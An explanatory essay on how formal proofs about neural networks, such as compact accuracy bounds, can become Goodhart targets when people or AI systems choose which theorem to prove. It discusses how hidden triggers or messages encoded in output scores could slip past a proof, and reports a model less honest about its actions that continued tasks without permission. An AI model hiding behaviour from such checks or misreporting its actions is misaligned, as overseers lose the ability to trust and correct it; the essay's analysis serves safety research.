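# Choosing which formal property to prove: can the theorem become a Goodhart target?

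## Background: proofs about neural networks and Goodhart's law

A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. This makes it a mathematical object, so people can prove theorems about it, much as they do about triangles or computer programs. Some AI safety researchers hope to use such theorems as evidence that a system is safe to deploy.

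Suppose the overseer responsible for a model asks whether it deceives its users, and receives a proof that it is at least 95% accurate on a test task. The proof is valid and nobody has lied, but the overseer has learned hardly anything about deception, because a deceptive model can also do well on an accuracy test. Somebody chose to prove accuracy, perhaps because they knew how to. The worry is that steady demand for proofs will keep pushing people towards properties they know how to prove. People usually treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that measures tend to become less reliable once people aim at them, but the law covers only part of the problem.

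### Statements, specifications and proof checkers

A theorem statement is the exact claim that a proof establishes, such as "The model answers at least 95% of the test questions correctly." A statement may have many proofs, long and short, or none. A statement about behaviour first needs a specification, which is a formal description of the behaviour someone wants or wants to forbid, precise enough to settle every case without further judgement. "Gives the right answer" becomes a specification once there is an answer key, but "is honest with users" is not yet precise enough to be one.

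Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved accuracy guarantees for small networks that pick out the largest number in a short list, and their general template shows where the specification enters. Take a model M, a distribution of inputs t paired with correct labels l, and a scoring function f that turns each label and output into a number. The theorem is then

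E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

or in words, the model's average score over the distribution is at least b. For the overseer's proof, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the distribution is the test task, and b is 0.95. The number b is the bound. Gross and colleagues describe the template as fully general, and so it is, for any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification". An overseer worried about deception would need an f that returns a number for how deceptive an output is, and the template does not supply one.

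A bound can also be true but useless. We can prove that any model is at least 0% accurate without looking at its weights, and such a bound is called vacuous. At the other extreme, running the model on every possible input gives a perfect bound, its exact accuracy, but takes far too much computation for any large model. A compact proof lies between these extremes. Checking it takes much less computation than running the model on every input, and its bound may still be useful.

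A machine can check a proof. *Formal proof and trust* defines a formal proof as a computer file with enough information for a relatively simple program, the proof checker, to build the full derivation. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview with the lead author of the compact-proofs paper, Filan (2025) compares the software to a programming language in which people write proofs as programs, which compile if the proof works and fail to compile if it has a hole. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof with a hole.

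Soundness guarantees less than people sometimes assume. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagines someone offering a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem. He asks separately whether the file is really a derivation in the stated formal system and whether its final formula is really Fermat's last theorem. Independent checkers can verify the derivation, and a sceptic can come to trust a checker by reading its code, provided that the code is short. A footnote reports J Moore's remark that, until Shankar used the prover NQTHM to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem, its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs.

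A human reader has to decide whether the formula is Fermat's theorem by comparing the formal statement with what they meant. The comparison is easy for Fermat because the theorem is one line of arithmetic that everybody writes in much the same way. An overseer has a further problem that Pollack's mathematician doesn't have. The formal statement in the opening case is about accuracy and matches its English description exactly, but the overseer asked about something else. No checker could have caught this, since a checker's inputs are a statement and a proof, not the overseer's concern.

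### Why interpretability researchers turned to proof

Mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse engineer a trained network and produce a mechanistic explanation, which is an account of the algorithm that the weights carry out. In his talk slides, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross listed "catching deception" first among the possible uses. But an informal explanation can be persuasive and false. A label such as "this neuron responds to legal language" may fit the dozen passages that a reader inspects and fail on the next. In the interview with Filan, Gross said he admired OpenAI's work in which a GPT model wrote labels for the neurons of another, but he asked how far anyone should trust that the neurons do what their labels suggest.

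Automation makes this worse. If a system is rewarded whenever a judge finds its explanation convincing, training will favour convincing explanations whether or not they are true. Scoring explanations by a formula does not by itself solve the problem. Gross complained in the same slides that "Existing metrics are too easy to Goodhart". These metrics measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the network's real workings. A record of running the model on every relevant input is perfectly faithful but explains nothing.

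Proof looked like a way to deal with both problems. A proof based on a false explanation gives a weaker bound, and a proof that just records running the network on every input is long. Slides from a talk at the Topos Institute (2024) summarize the appeal as "If we can measure it, we can optimize for it", and rank formal proof as the highest standard of trustworthiness for an automated pipeline. Gross told Filan that a very powerful optimiser would need a solid target that "it can't Goodhart against". Proof seems to provide such a target once someone has fixed the statement, because eloquence can't produce a short proof of a tight bound. But someone has to choose that statement, and Filan said later in the conversation that it was not obvious to him which property anyone should want to prove for very large models.

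### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, credit the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

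Neither sentence explains how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In the paper's basic model, a regulator wants states of the world with a high value of the goal G but can observe only a proxy M, so it keeps only the states in which M is at least some threshold c. Selection pressure means raising c. The paper does not discuss proofs, but the model applies to them fairly naturally. The regulator becomes the overseer, a state is a neural network together with a theorem about it, M is something checkable such as the size of the bound, and G is what the overseer cares about, such as honesty towards users. The paper then distinguishes four mechanisms that cause the collapse and often occur together.

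Regressional Goodhart requires only a noisy proxy. If the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise, then picking a high M selects for lucky noise as well as a high G, so the goal will predictably fall short of the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Similarly, an overseer choosing a theorem might try a hundred candidate statements on twenty models of known honesty, adopt the one whose bounds fit best, and find that it does worse on the next twenty because part of the fit was luck. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact proxy can avoid the effect, whereas *Embedded Agency* rates it the easiest variant to beat ("just use Bayes!"). These views are compatible, because an overseer who knows the size of the noise can discount for it and expect the shortfall, even though the proxy remains inexact.

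Extremal Goodhart happens when selection moves things into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The relationship may have been only an approximation that worked in the middle of the range, or the world may behave differently at the extreme. The instrument may also fail there, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. An overseer who has seen truthfulness rise with proved accuracy between 60% and 90% might adopt a theorem that requires 99.9%, and find that the only models that meet it have memorised the test. *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change is sharp and appears only as the system scales up.

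In causal Goodhart, the regulator intervenes on states instead of selecting among them. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure of learning without changing how much students have learned. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen without any mistake about the facts, because the intervention itself breaks the link between the measure and the goal. The same problem can affect a theorem. Suppose an overseer chooses the property "the model cites a source in at least 95% of its answers" because careful training has so far produced both citations and honesty. Fine-tuning for citations alone can then break the link between the two. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in reward models, which are networks that learn to predict how good an answer is. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length,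 and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. The standard illustration is the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A developer who knows that approval depends on a theorem about honesty might look through the statements the overseer would accept and propose the one that its misleading model already satisfies. The second party could also be an AI system. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) excluded adversarial effects from its measurements on the grounds that its models were too weak to carry out such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for strong enough models.

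El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the proxy further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which doing so harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi refine this distinction by writing the proxy as M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between proxy and goal, and asking what happens to G among cases where M exceeds a threshold m, as m grows without limit.

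Suppose first that G and ξ are normally distributed and that G varies more than ξ. As the selection threshold rises, the correlation between proxy and goal approaches zero among the selected cases, but the expected goal keeps rising. If G and ξ are independent, with variances of 4 and 1, the expected goal grows by about 0.8 for every unit added to the threshold, since 4/(4+1) = 0.8. The overseer still gets most of what they wanted, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

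The outcome is much worse in the other case, where the goal follows an exponential distribution, the discrepancy has a heavy tail (enormous values are rare but not negligible), and the discrepancy tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Very high proxy values then come almost entirely from the discrepancy. As the threshold m rises, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to (η/m)^(b−1), where η and b set the scale and shape of the discrepancy (this b is unrelated to the bound of a theorem). With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter. In this construction, a larger b gives the discrepancy a thinner tail but makes the expected goal fall faster.

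In Majka and El-Mhamdi's results, the effect of optimizing a proxy ranges from harmless to disastrous. They concede that in real settings people have access only to proxies, not to the goal or the discrepancy between goal and proxy. An overseer therefore can't use these results to determine how harmful it would be to optimize a proved bound as a proxy for a model's honesty.

### Inadequate and over-optimised specifications

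Some specifications are inadequate from the start, before anyone optimizes against them. For example, if an overseer who fears deception adopts "the model never outputs the sentence 'I am lying'", nearly every deceptive model will already satisfy it. This failure comes from a mistake about what the statement covers, so it isn't a case of Goodhart's law.

An over-optimised specification was a tolerable proxy when the overseer adopted it, but became a worse one because people or systems optimised for it. Take the statement that in at least 95% of test cases, the model gives a user the same answer that it gives its developers in private. Suppose that the existing models that fail this standard are mostly ones that mislead users, so the statement is informative. A developer then trains a model to meet the standard, and the easiest way for the model to comply turns out to be giving the same false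 answer to both users and developers. The theorem is still true and the proof still passes the checker, but the overseer can no longer infer honesty from it. Only this fault is Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* calls a "misspecification-amplifying effect". It requires a gap, perhaps a slight one, between the specification and what the overseer wants, and then optimisation that widens it.

The two faults call for different precautions. An overseer can often catch an inadequate specification by reading it carefully or by trying it on a few models already known to deceive. The statement about matching answers would pass both tests when first adopted. To find out whether it still captures the concern after the pressure has been applied, the overseer has to compare the two again, and for deception that comparison is hard to make at any time.

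Both faults can occur together when a developer optimises the choice of statement. Suppose an overseer accepts whichever honesty-related theorem has the tightest bound, a rule that worked reasonably well while researchers proposed statements for their own reasons. A developer now tries fifty statements and submits the accuracy theorem because it was the one they could prove. That theorem was never informative about deception, so it was always an inadequate specification. The developer has also over-optimised against the overseer's rule for accepting theorems, and nothing in the proof would show this.

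## What a compact proof certifies

An overseer who accepts a valid proof learns that one statement is true of one network. It is easiest to judge how useful this is in very small networks, where we can try every possible input and compare the guarantee with what the network does. Gross and colleagues give the fullest example, using networks that pick the largest number in a short list.

### The statement and the two parts of its proof

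The template E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b leaves open the score f, the distribution D of labelled inputs and the bound b. People choose f, which defines what counts as a good output, and D, which defines which inputs count and how heavily. They can also decide how large a bound would be useful, but b can only be as large as they can prove. In the experiments, f is accuracy and D gives every possible input the same weight.

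The proof is built from a program, C, and an argument, Q. C reads a network's weights and returns a number, and Q shows that this number never exceeds the network's true average score, whatever the weights. Running C on a particular network's weights gives that network's bound, b, and the complete proof is Q plus a record of the run. C could return zero or try every input, but the interesting programs skip most inputs and use the weights to bound the network's score on them from below.

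Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic C performs, because the record of the run is far longer than Q. Q holds for all weights, so they could write it once and apply it to every network of the same design. For the same reason, a mistaken explanation of a network cannot make its bound false.

Q is about exact real numbers, but computers round. An appendix explains how to account for this by proving that rounding changes the computed bound by less than some ε and the network's score by less than some ε′, and then claiming only b − ε − ε′. Gross and colleagues leave this step to future work. The rounding errors are probably tiny here, but the published bounds are proved only for a version of each network that uses exact arithmetic.

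### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The paper calls this task Max-of-K, with K = 4. Transformers are the design behind today's language models, but these have only one layer and a single attention head. An attention head computes how much weight to give each input number and passes on a weighted mixture. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly.

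The researchers then reverse engineered one network and checked that the others work the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so the largest number gets most of the weight, and the rest of the head copies that number to the output. The output depends little on the order of the four numbers or on the direct path, a connection that carries the last number to the output without passing through the head.

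There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and the brute-force proof runs the network on all of them. Another proof needs much less computation because it uses the fact that the network consists of a few separate paths whose contributions add up. For example, the researchers prove that a network of this design must get the input 12, 50, 7, 30 right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. These simpler inputs keep 50 as the maximum and 30 in last place, and fill the remaining places with copies of 50, 30 and at most one of 12 and 7. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers. The paper calls this the cubic proof because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens (here the 64 numbers).

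To run in less than cubic time, the program can't check every combination of the maximum, the last number and a third number. Instead, it groups all numbers well below the maximum and uses the worst case among them. It also bounds the network's components separately and adds the results, which can make the bound much looser. Suppose that one component contributes −3 when the last number is small and +3 when it is large, and that another does the reverse. Their sum is always zero, but adding their separate worst cases gives −6, which would require the last number to be small and large at once. The paper's "mean+diff trick" moves the predictable part of one component into the other before taking the worst cases, which gives the correct answer of zero in this example.

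Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: the brute-force proof, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
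| Sub-cubic, with a crude approximation of the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof reduces computation by only a further factor of 16, and its bound is another 25 points lower. The proofs in the last three rows are roughly the same length but give very different bounds, so the difference comes from how well each proof uses the structure of the network. The bound in the bottom row is practically vacuous, since it guarantees a correct answer on about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

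The savings in computation increase with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof certified 88.4% accuracy on average, in under two minutes. This is good evidence that a proof can cover an input space far too large to search, at least for a simple task and a network that people understand almost completely.

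### Proof as worst-case ablation

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation. They replace the values of the parts of the network they believe are unimportant with zeros or averages, and see whether performance holds up. This test can be too lenient, because an average value may happen to be harmless. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", in which the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt performance most. If the network would still return the largest number under those conditions, it must also do so with its real values.

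A proof has to cover every case that hasn't been ruled out, which makes it strong evidence but is also why short proofs so often fail. Suppose we add up 1,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total will typically be around 0.3 in size, but if they all agree, it will be 10. Someone who can't show that the signs are random has to assume the total could be 10.

Something similar happens inside the attention head. How strongly the head attends to each number depends on a product of several matrices. This product is very simple, with a main component about 620 times larger than the next, but multiplying the matrices out takes a lot of computation. A shorter proof has to simplify each matrix first and bound the error from what it discards. The discarded parts look like small random noise, but the researchers had no quick way to show that they don't reinforce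 one another in the product, so the proof has to allow for the possibility that they do. The error estimate is then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound becomes trivial.

Gross and colleagues speculate that many networks have no short, humanly readable reason why such errors fail to build up. If they are right, better interpretability tools would not remove the problem. They suggest that later work might settle for guarantees about the typical case instead of the worst case. This seems reasonable for harmless noise but is less attractive to an overseer who suspects concealment. A developer who wanted to hide something in the weights would have reason to make it look like noise, and a typical-case argument would treat it as harmless.

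### Why length and tightness go together

If researchers scored proofs only by the tightness of the bound, brute force would always score best. Scoring only by length would favor the empty proof, which gives a bound of 0%. To do well on both scores, a proof has to exploit something true about the network. Members of the project have these two tricks in mind when they say that proof length avoids "trivial Goodharting".

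The results mostly support this. Among the sub-cubic proofs that treat the attention head's preferences as perfectly simple, the bound tends to be tighter for networks where that assumption is closer to the truth. But even in the strategy with the clearest trend, how close it is accounts for only about 41% of the variation. Across all strategies the pattern reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute the reversal to compression, since people use understanding to shorten proofs and shortening nearly always loses something. We can therefore infer little about the quality of an explanation from a loose bound unless we also know how short the proof was.

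All of this assumes that the statement is settled before anyone writes the proof. Suppose the person writing the proof can also choose f, and picks a score that equals 1 for every output. The average score is then exactly 1, the bound is tight, and the proof takes one line. The proof is shorter and the bound tighter than any in the table, but the result is worthless. Gross has argued that compactness reduces this worry too, but the Max-of-K experiments can't test that claim because they use the same f and D throughout.

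### What a bound of 0.9531 leaves open

The cubic proof's average bound is 0.9531, so it guarantees a correct answer on 95.31% of the 16,777,216 inputs. The remaining 787,000 or so, which have no guarantee, are the proof's slack. An average network gets only about 13,000 inputs wrong in total, so it answers most of these correctly, but the proof is too coarse to show this.

Now suppose somebody has planted a hidden trigger in the network, a rare input pattern that makes it behave differently. The pattern occurs in one input in a million, or about 17 inputs, and on these the network returns the smallest number instead of the largest. This lowers its accuracy by one part in a million. The slack is more than 46,000 times as large as that loss, so the theorem can hold with the same bound for both the clean network and the tampered one.

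A tighter bound would help less than we might expect. To rule out even one wrong answer, b would have to be greater than 1 − 1/16,777,216, or about 0.99999994. But an average network makes about 13,000 ordinary mistakes, so no valid proof, even by brute force, can reach that figure for it. However good the proof is, an average score doesn't separate rare, serious failures from common, harmless ones. Random testing has much the same weakness. A test of 384,000 random inputs, as many as each network saw in training, would miss all 17 about two times out of three.

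The computation behind the proof contains more information than the theorem. The programs bound the network's performance separately on many groups of inputs, so an overseer could find out which groups have a full guarantee. Any trigger must lie in the remaining groups, and running a small network on 787,000 inputs is easy. But the number of inputs without a guarantee grows with the input space. For lists of 20 numbers, a bound of 88.4% leaves more than 10³⁵ such inputs, too many to search.

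The theorem also doesn't cover inputs to which D gives no weight. Max-of-K has no such inputs, because D includes every list that the network can read. For a language model, however, a D built from a collection of documents leaves out most of what users might type. Gross and colleagues suggest choosing a D broad enough to include whatever an adversary or a new setting might bring. The theorem then covers unusual inputs, but each counts for very little in the average, so a rare failure can still fit within the slack. The method allows an overseer to give suspicious inputs extra weight, but this requires knowing which inputs to suspect.

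Finally, the theorem covers only what f scores. For each input the network produces 64 numbers, one for every possible answer, and accuracy depends only on which is highest. A network could pick the right answer every time while encoding a message in the order of the other 63, and a brute-force proof would still give a perfect accuracy bound. The researchers note that their method extends fairly easily to log-loss, which also depends on how strongly the network favours the right answer. Some changes to the other 63 numbers would affect log-loss, but swapping them around would not, so it would still miss a message carried by their order.

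### Later proofs and what they prove

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, kept accuracy as the property to prove and moved to a harder task. Their networks take two rearrangements of five objects and learn to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as performing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements of five objects, which gives 14,400 possible pairs.

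Their proof compares the real network with an idealised one. The researchers write down their explanation of the network, and the program uses it to build a version that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair, the program calculates how far the right answer's score is above the highest wrong answer's score in the idealised network. It then computes an upper limit on how much the real network could reduce this lead. If the lead is 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must still give the right answer. The certified accuracy is the share of pairs that pass this test. The idealised network is so symmetrical that a single run checks all its answers, which accounts for most of the saving.

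Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all of which answer perfectly or almost perfectly. The proof certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and took about a third of the time of brute force (0.75 seconds against 2.20). For roughly half of the networks it certified 0%. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. A bound of 0% here therefore reflects a gap in the researchers' understanding, and an overseer would be wrong to read it as a sign that the network misbehaves.

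The same paper contains the best evidence that proofs can catch what other tests miss. Stander and colleagues had earlier proposed a different explanation of these networks and supported it with causal interventions, which change a network's internal values and record the effect on its output. Wu and colleagues also turned this explanation into a proof, which gave only vacuous bounds on every network. When they repeated the interventions on a network to which the explanation could not apply, the results again seemed to support it. They are cautious about the vacuous bounds, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves judgement and they may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

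Work on modular addition proves something other than accuracy. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59, so that 45 + 20 gives 6. Earlier researchers had described most of such a network but left one layer unexplained. This layer, known as an MLP, contains 512 neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron acts like a thin rectangle, with its weights giving the width and its activity the height. The exact area is

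∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

where the integral runs over a full circle, a and b are the numbers to add, c is a candidate answer, k is one of a handful of frequencies that the network uses, and ReLU is the operation that replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer, so areas of this kind are just what the network needs.

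The theorem limits how far the sum of rectangles can be from the true area. The curve is never steeper than 2, so its height can change by at most twice the distance from the point where a neuron samples it. Adding up these limits over all the neurons, plus a small correction for neurons that sit slightly out of position, gives an error bound. The calculation doesn't use a, b or c, so a single calculation covers every input, and the computation required grows only with the number of neurons.

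For the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the bound on the error is between 48% and 70% of the typical size of the area, depending on the frequency, while the real error is between 3% and 5%. They call the bound non-vacuous because it is below 100%, which is roughly the error of assuming that the layer outputs nothing. That is a reasonable standard for testing whether the layer does this kind of calculation. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network gets even one answer right, because it leaves out several smaller contributions to the output. The paper leaves a bound that includes all of them to future work. The researchers know that the network is 100% accurate only because they could test all 3,481 input pairs. The term "non-vacuous bounds" can easily obscure the difference between the two projects, since Wu and colleagues bounded accuracy and Yip and colleagues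 bounded the error of one layer's arithmetic.

In all this work, people had to devise the proof by hand for each type of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate that step for language models that write simple children's stories. The largest part of the work uses a model with 33 million parameters. A crosscoder is a second, simpler network trained to describe the model. It expresses the activity in many of the model's layers at once as a combination of features from one shared list, and ideally each feature corresponds to something a person could recognise. The hope is that a general recipe could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes.

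The property here is loss, meaning the distance between the model's final output and the correct one, so a lower value is better and the theorem sets an upper limit. In a simplified setting, let a be the model's final activity, r the crosscoder's reconstruction of it, and y the correct output. By the triangle inequality,

‖a − y‖ ≤ ‖a − r‖ + ‖r − y‖

A program can compute the distance from r to y directly. To limit the distance from a to r, the derivation goes through the model one layer at a time. If the reconstruction is off by at most ε before a layer, then after it the error is at most

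K·ε + τ

where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. The term τ measures how far the layer's output would be from the crosscoder's next reconstruction if the layer received the previous reconstruction as its input. Part of τ arises because features interact. The recipe treats each feature as if it acted alone, but a neuron may respond to several at once, and their joint effect need not equal the sum of their separate effects. For an MLP layer, the derivation picks the feature with the greatest influence on each neuron and counts all the others as possible error.

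Because this method multiplies by K at each layer, its error bound grows very quickly in a deep model. If each of four layers could stretch a difference tenfold, the bound on an initial error would grow 10,000-fold, even before adding any τ. The Max-of-K proofs faced a similar difficulty, since nobody can show without a lot of computation that the errors don't reinforce one another. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total feature activity at a typical neuron, which leaves a lot to count as error. The researchers raised this share to 80% by penalising interactions while training the crosscoder, but this made the reconstruction about 20% worse. They changed only the crosscoder, not the language model, whereas later proposals would retrain the model itself to make proofs about it easier.

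*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports a non-vacuous bound for a single MLP layer and none for a full model. The recipe is incomplete because the researchers have only partly analysed attention layers and have not yet worked through layer normalisation, which rescales activity between layers. They present the measure of interaction as their main result, and they report that interactions stand out in a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a trigger word. They base that finding on measurements from sample texts and give no theorem about the trigger.

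If somebody completes the recipe and makes the bounds tight, the resulting theorem will put an upper limit on the model's average loss on its training data. An overseer will learn from it how well the model continues stories like those it has already seen. In the sleeper-agent experiment, the researchers trained the crosscoder on text with no examples of the trigger, and a loss bound computed over the same text would give the trigger no weight.

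## The argument that pressure moves to the choice of theorem

Researchers chose to bound accuracy, loss or the error of a single layer to find out whether such proofs were possible. Nobody used the results to decide whether a model was safe. The worry about the choice of theorem concerns a later stage, when approval, funding or an AI system's reward depends on having a proof.

1. A sound proof checker stops a false explanation of a network from earning a bound that the network does not meet.
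2. The checker takes the theorem statement as given, so somebody has to choose the statement without its help.
3. Whoever chooses gains from having proofs, tight bounds or short proofs.
4. The statements that are easiest to prove differ systematically from what overseers fear.
5. So more pressure for proofs produces more proofs, but the proofs have less to do with what overseers fear.

### How gaming could pass from the explanation to the statement

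The Max-of-K experiments support the claim about checkers. A researcher who misunderstands one of those networks gets a weaker bound, but the bound is still true. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that a rival explanation of their group-operation networks yielded only vacuous bounds, even though it had passed causal tests. Once the statement to be proved is fixed, a researcher gains nothing by writing a persuasive but false explanation.

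Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used library for testing Python programs on randomised inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he further argues that proofs about neural networks are irrelevant if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, and that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The objection about rounding is too strong for small networks, where researchers can bound the rounding error separately. The objection about size is more serious, but it doesn't solve the overseer's problem. If people must produce proofs and can't prove anything useful about a large model, they will prove something about a smaller model or one component of the large one, so the theorem will be even further from what the overseer cares about.

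Somebody clearly has to choose which statement to prove. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties that should always hold, the specification that describes a system, the implementation that carries it out, and the real world in which it runs, and he sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between them. A proof can close the gap between specification and implementation, but the overseer must still ask whether the specification captures the property and whether the formal setting matches the world.

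A second proof could help check the choice of theorem, but somebody would have to choose what that proof shows too. For example, a developer who proves that a model gives users and developers the same answer in every test case could also prove that this implies a broader statement, such as "no user receives an answer that the developers have not seen".

A proof checker cannot assess the choice of statement, but other software can help people examine that choice without making it for them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), which defends one programme for proving AI systems safe, suggests using narrow AI systems to find surprising implications of a draft specification. A tool might show that the statement about matching answers permits a model to tell everyone the same lie. A person would still have to recognise this as the thing they feared, but they would be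 much more likely to notice it.

### Who chooses, and what each gains

A paper with a non-vacuous bound on accuracy is easier to publish than one with a vacuous bound on deception, so we should expect researchers to work mostly on properties they can handle. The compact-proof papers fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence of gaming, because the researchers had a good scientific reason to choose tasks small enough to check by brute force and reported plainly what they had proved. Researchers would also win more credit for a theorem that settled a question overseers care about, which gives them a reason to attempt the harder statements.

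An easy result would become a problem if somebody presented it as an answer to a different question. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this already happens in formal verification for AI, where he has seen many papers that "substantially over-claim". This is one practitioner's opinion, and he gives only a few examples.

A developer may need to persuade reviewers that a model is safe enough to train further or release. One way is to present a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can combine test results, records of past incidents and expert judgement. Unlike with a formal proof, no program can check that its conclusion follows. A theorem could be one piece of its evidence.

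In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI's *Research and releases* describes as initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, and not deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The recommended safeguards include reviewing training data, isolating models from outside systems and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. The evidence for most of these would come from tests and records rather than theorems.

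The developer still has an incentive to choose the easier theorem. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage, and that its new requirements slow the pace of releases. Evidence that satisfies the reviewers sooner is therefore worth money. Suppose the reviewers ask for at least one formal guarantee. The developer can try to prove something about the model's honesty, which nobody knows how to do, or prove that the firewall rules around the training computers permit no connection to the internet. The firewall theorem may well be worth having, but a reviewer who only counts formal guarantees will give the developer as much credit for it as for a proof about honesty, even though it leaves the question about honesty open.

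A similar problem can arise without any theorems. In his 2026 newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but wants a misaligned intention or attempt to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model strategically gives up. Completed actions are easier to document than intentions, but a developer that counts only completed actions could report a clean record for a model that keeps trying to escape. Mowshowitz doubts that the full list of measures would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

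Developers also have reasons to look for bad news. The same post quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and that it continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's guidelines also allow written dissents and require approval from senior leadership. This is evidence against assuming that a developer will always choose the most flattering evidence. It is weaker evidence about what a developer would do if it had both a worrying test result and a reassuring theorem.

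That combination is most tempting when there is little other evidence. In a scenario for safety cases, Anthropic imagines a model that might be able to undermine monitoring or deliberately underperform in tests. Its developers may have only circumstantial evidence or prior beliefs that it isn't strategically deceptive. They would very much welcome a formal guarantee, and might be less inclined than usual to ask whether it addressed deception.

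**An AI system** might also propose statements, and its incentives would depend on its training. Suppose a developer asks a model for thousands of statements related to honesty and rewards it each time an automatic prover proves one. Training will favour statements that the prover can handle, even if the model does not intend to mislead anyone. A model that did want to hide something could propose only statements that its own behaviour already satisfies, which would be adversarial Goodhart. AI systems have already met the wording of specifications without doing what people intended, and a system that helps write the specification has more opportunity to do this.

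Ammann recommends AI assistance with formal models but warns against automating the work completely, because that would expose people to the assistant's mistakes or scheming. She wants human experts to write the models with the assistant's help and to be able to audit the result. In a comment on her post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, describes a stricter division of labour. People give the AI a formal problem, the AI returns a solution with a proof, and a simple "gatekeeper" program checks the proof before the solution can affect anything. Under this arrangement, AI has no part in choosing the statement unless the people writing it turn to another AI for help, which they probably will if specifications grow long.

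### Do easy theorems miss what people fear?

The best support for this step comes from advocates of formal guarantees. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, such as that a robot must not collide with anything or that a drone must stay inside a region. Both requirements concern positions, which a program can represent as numbers.

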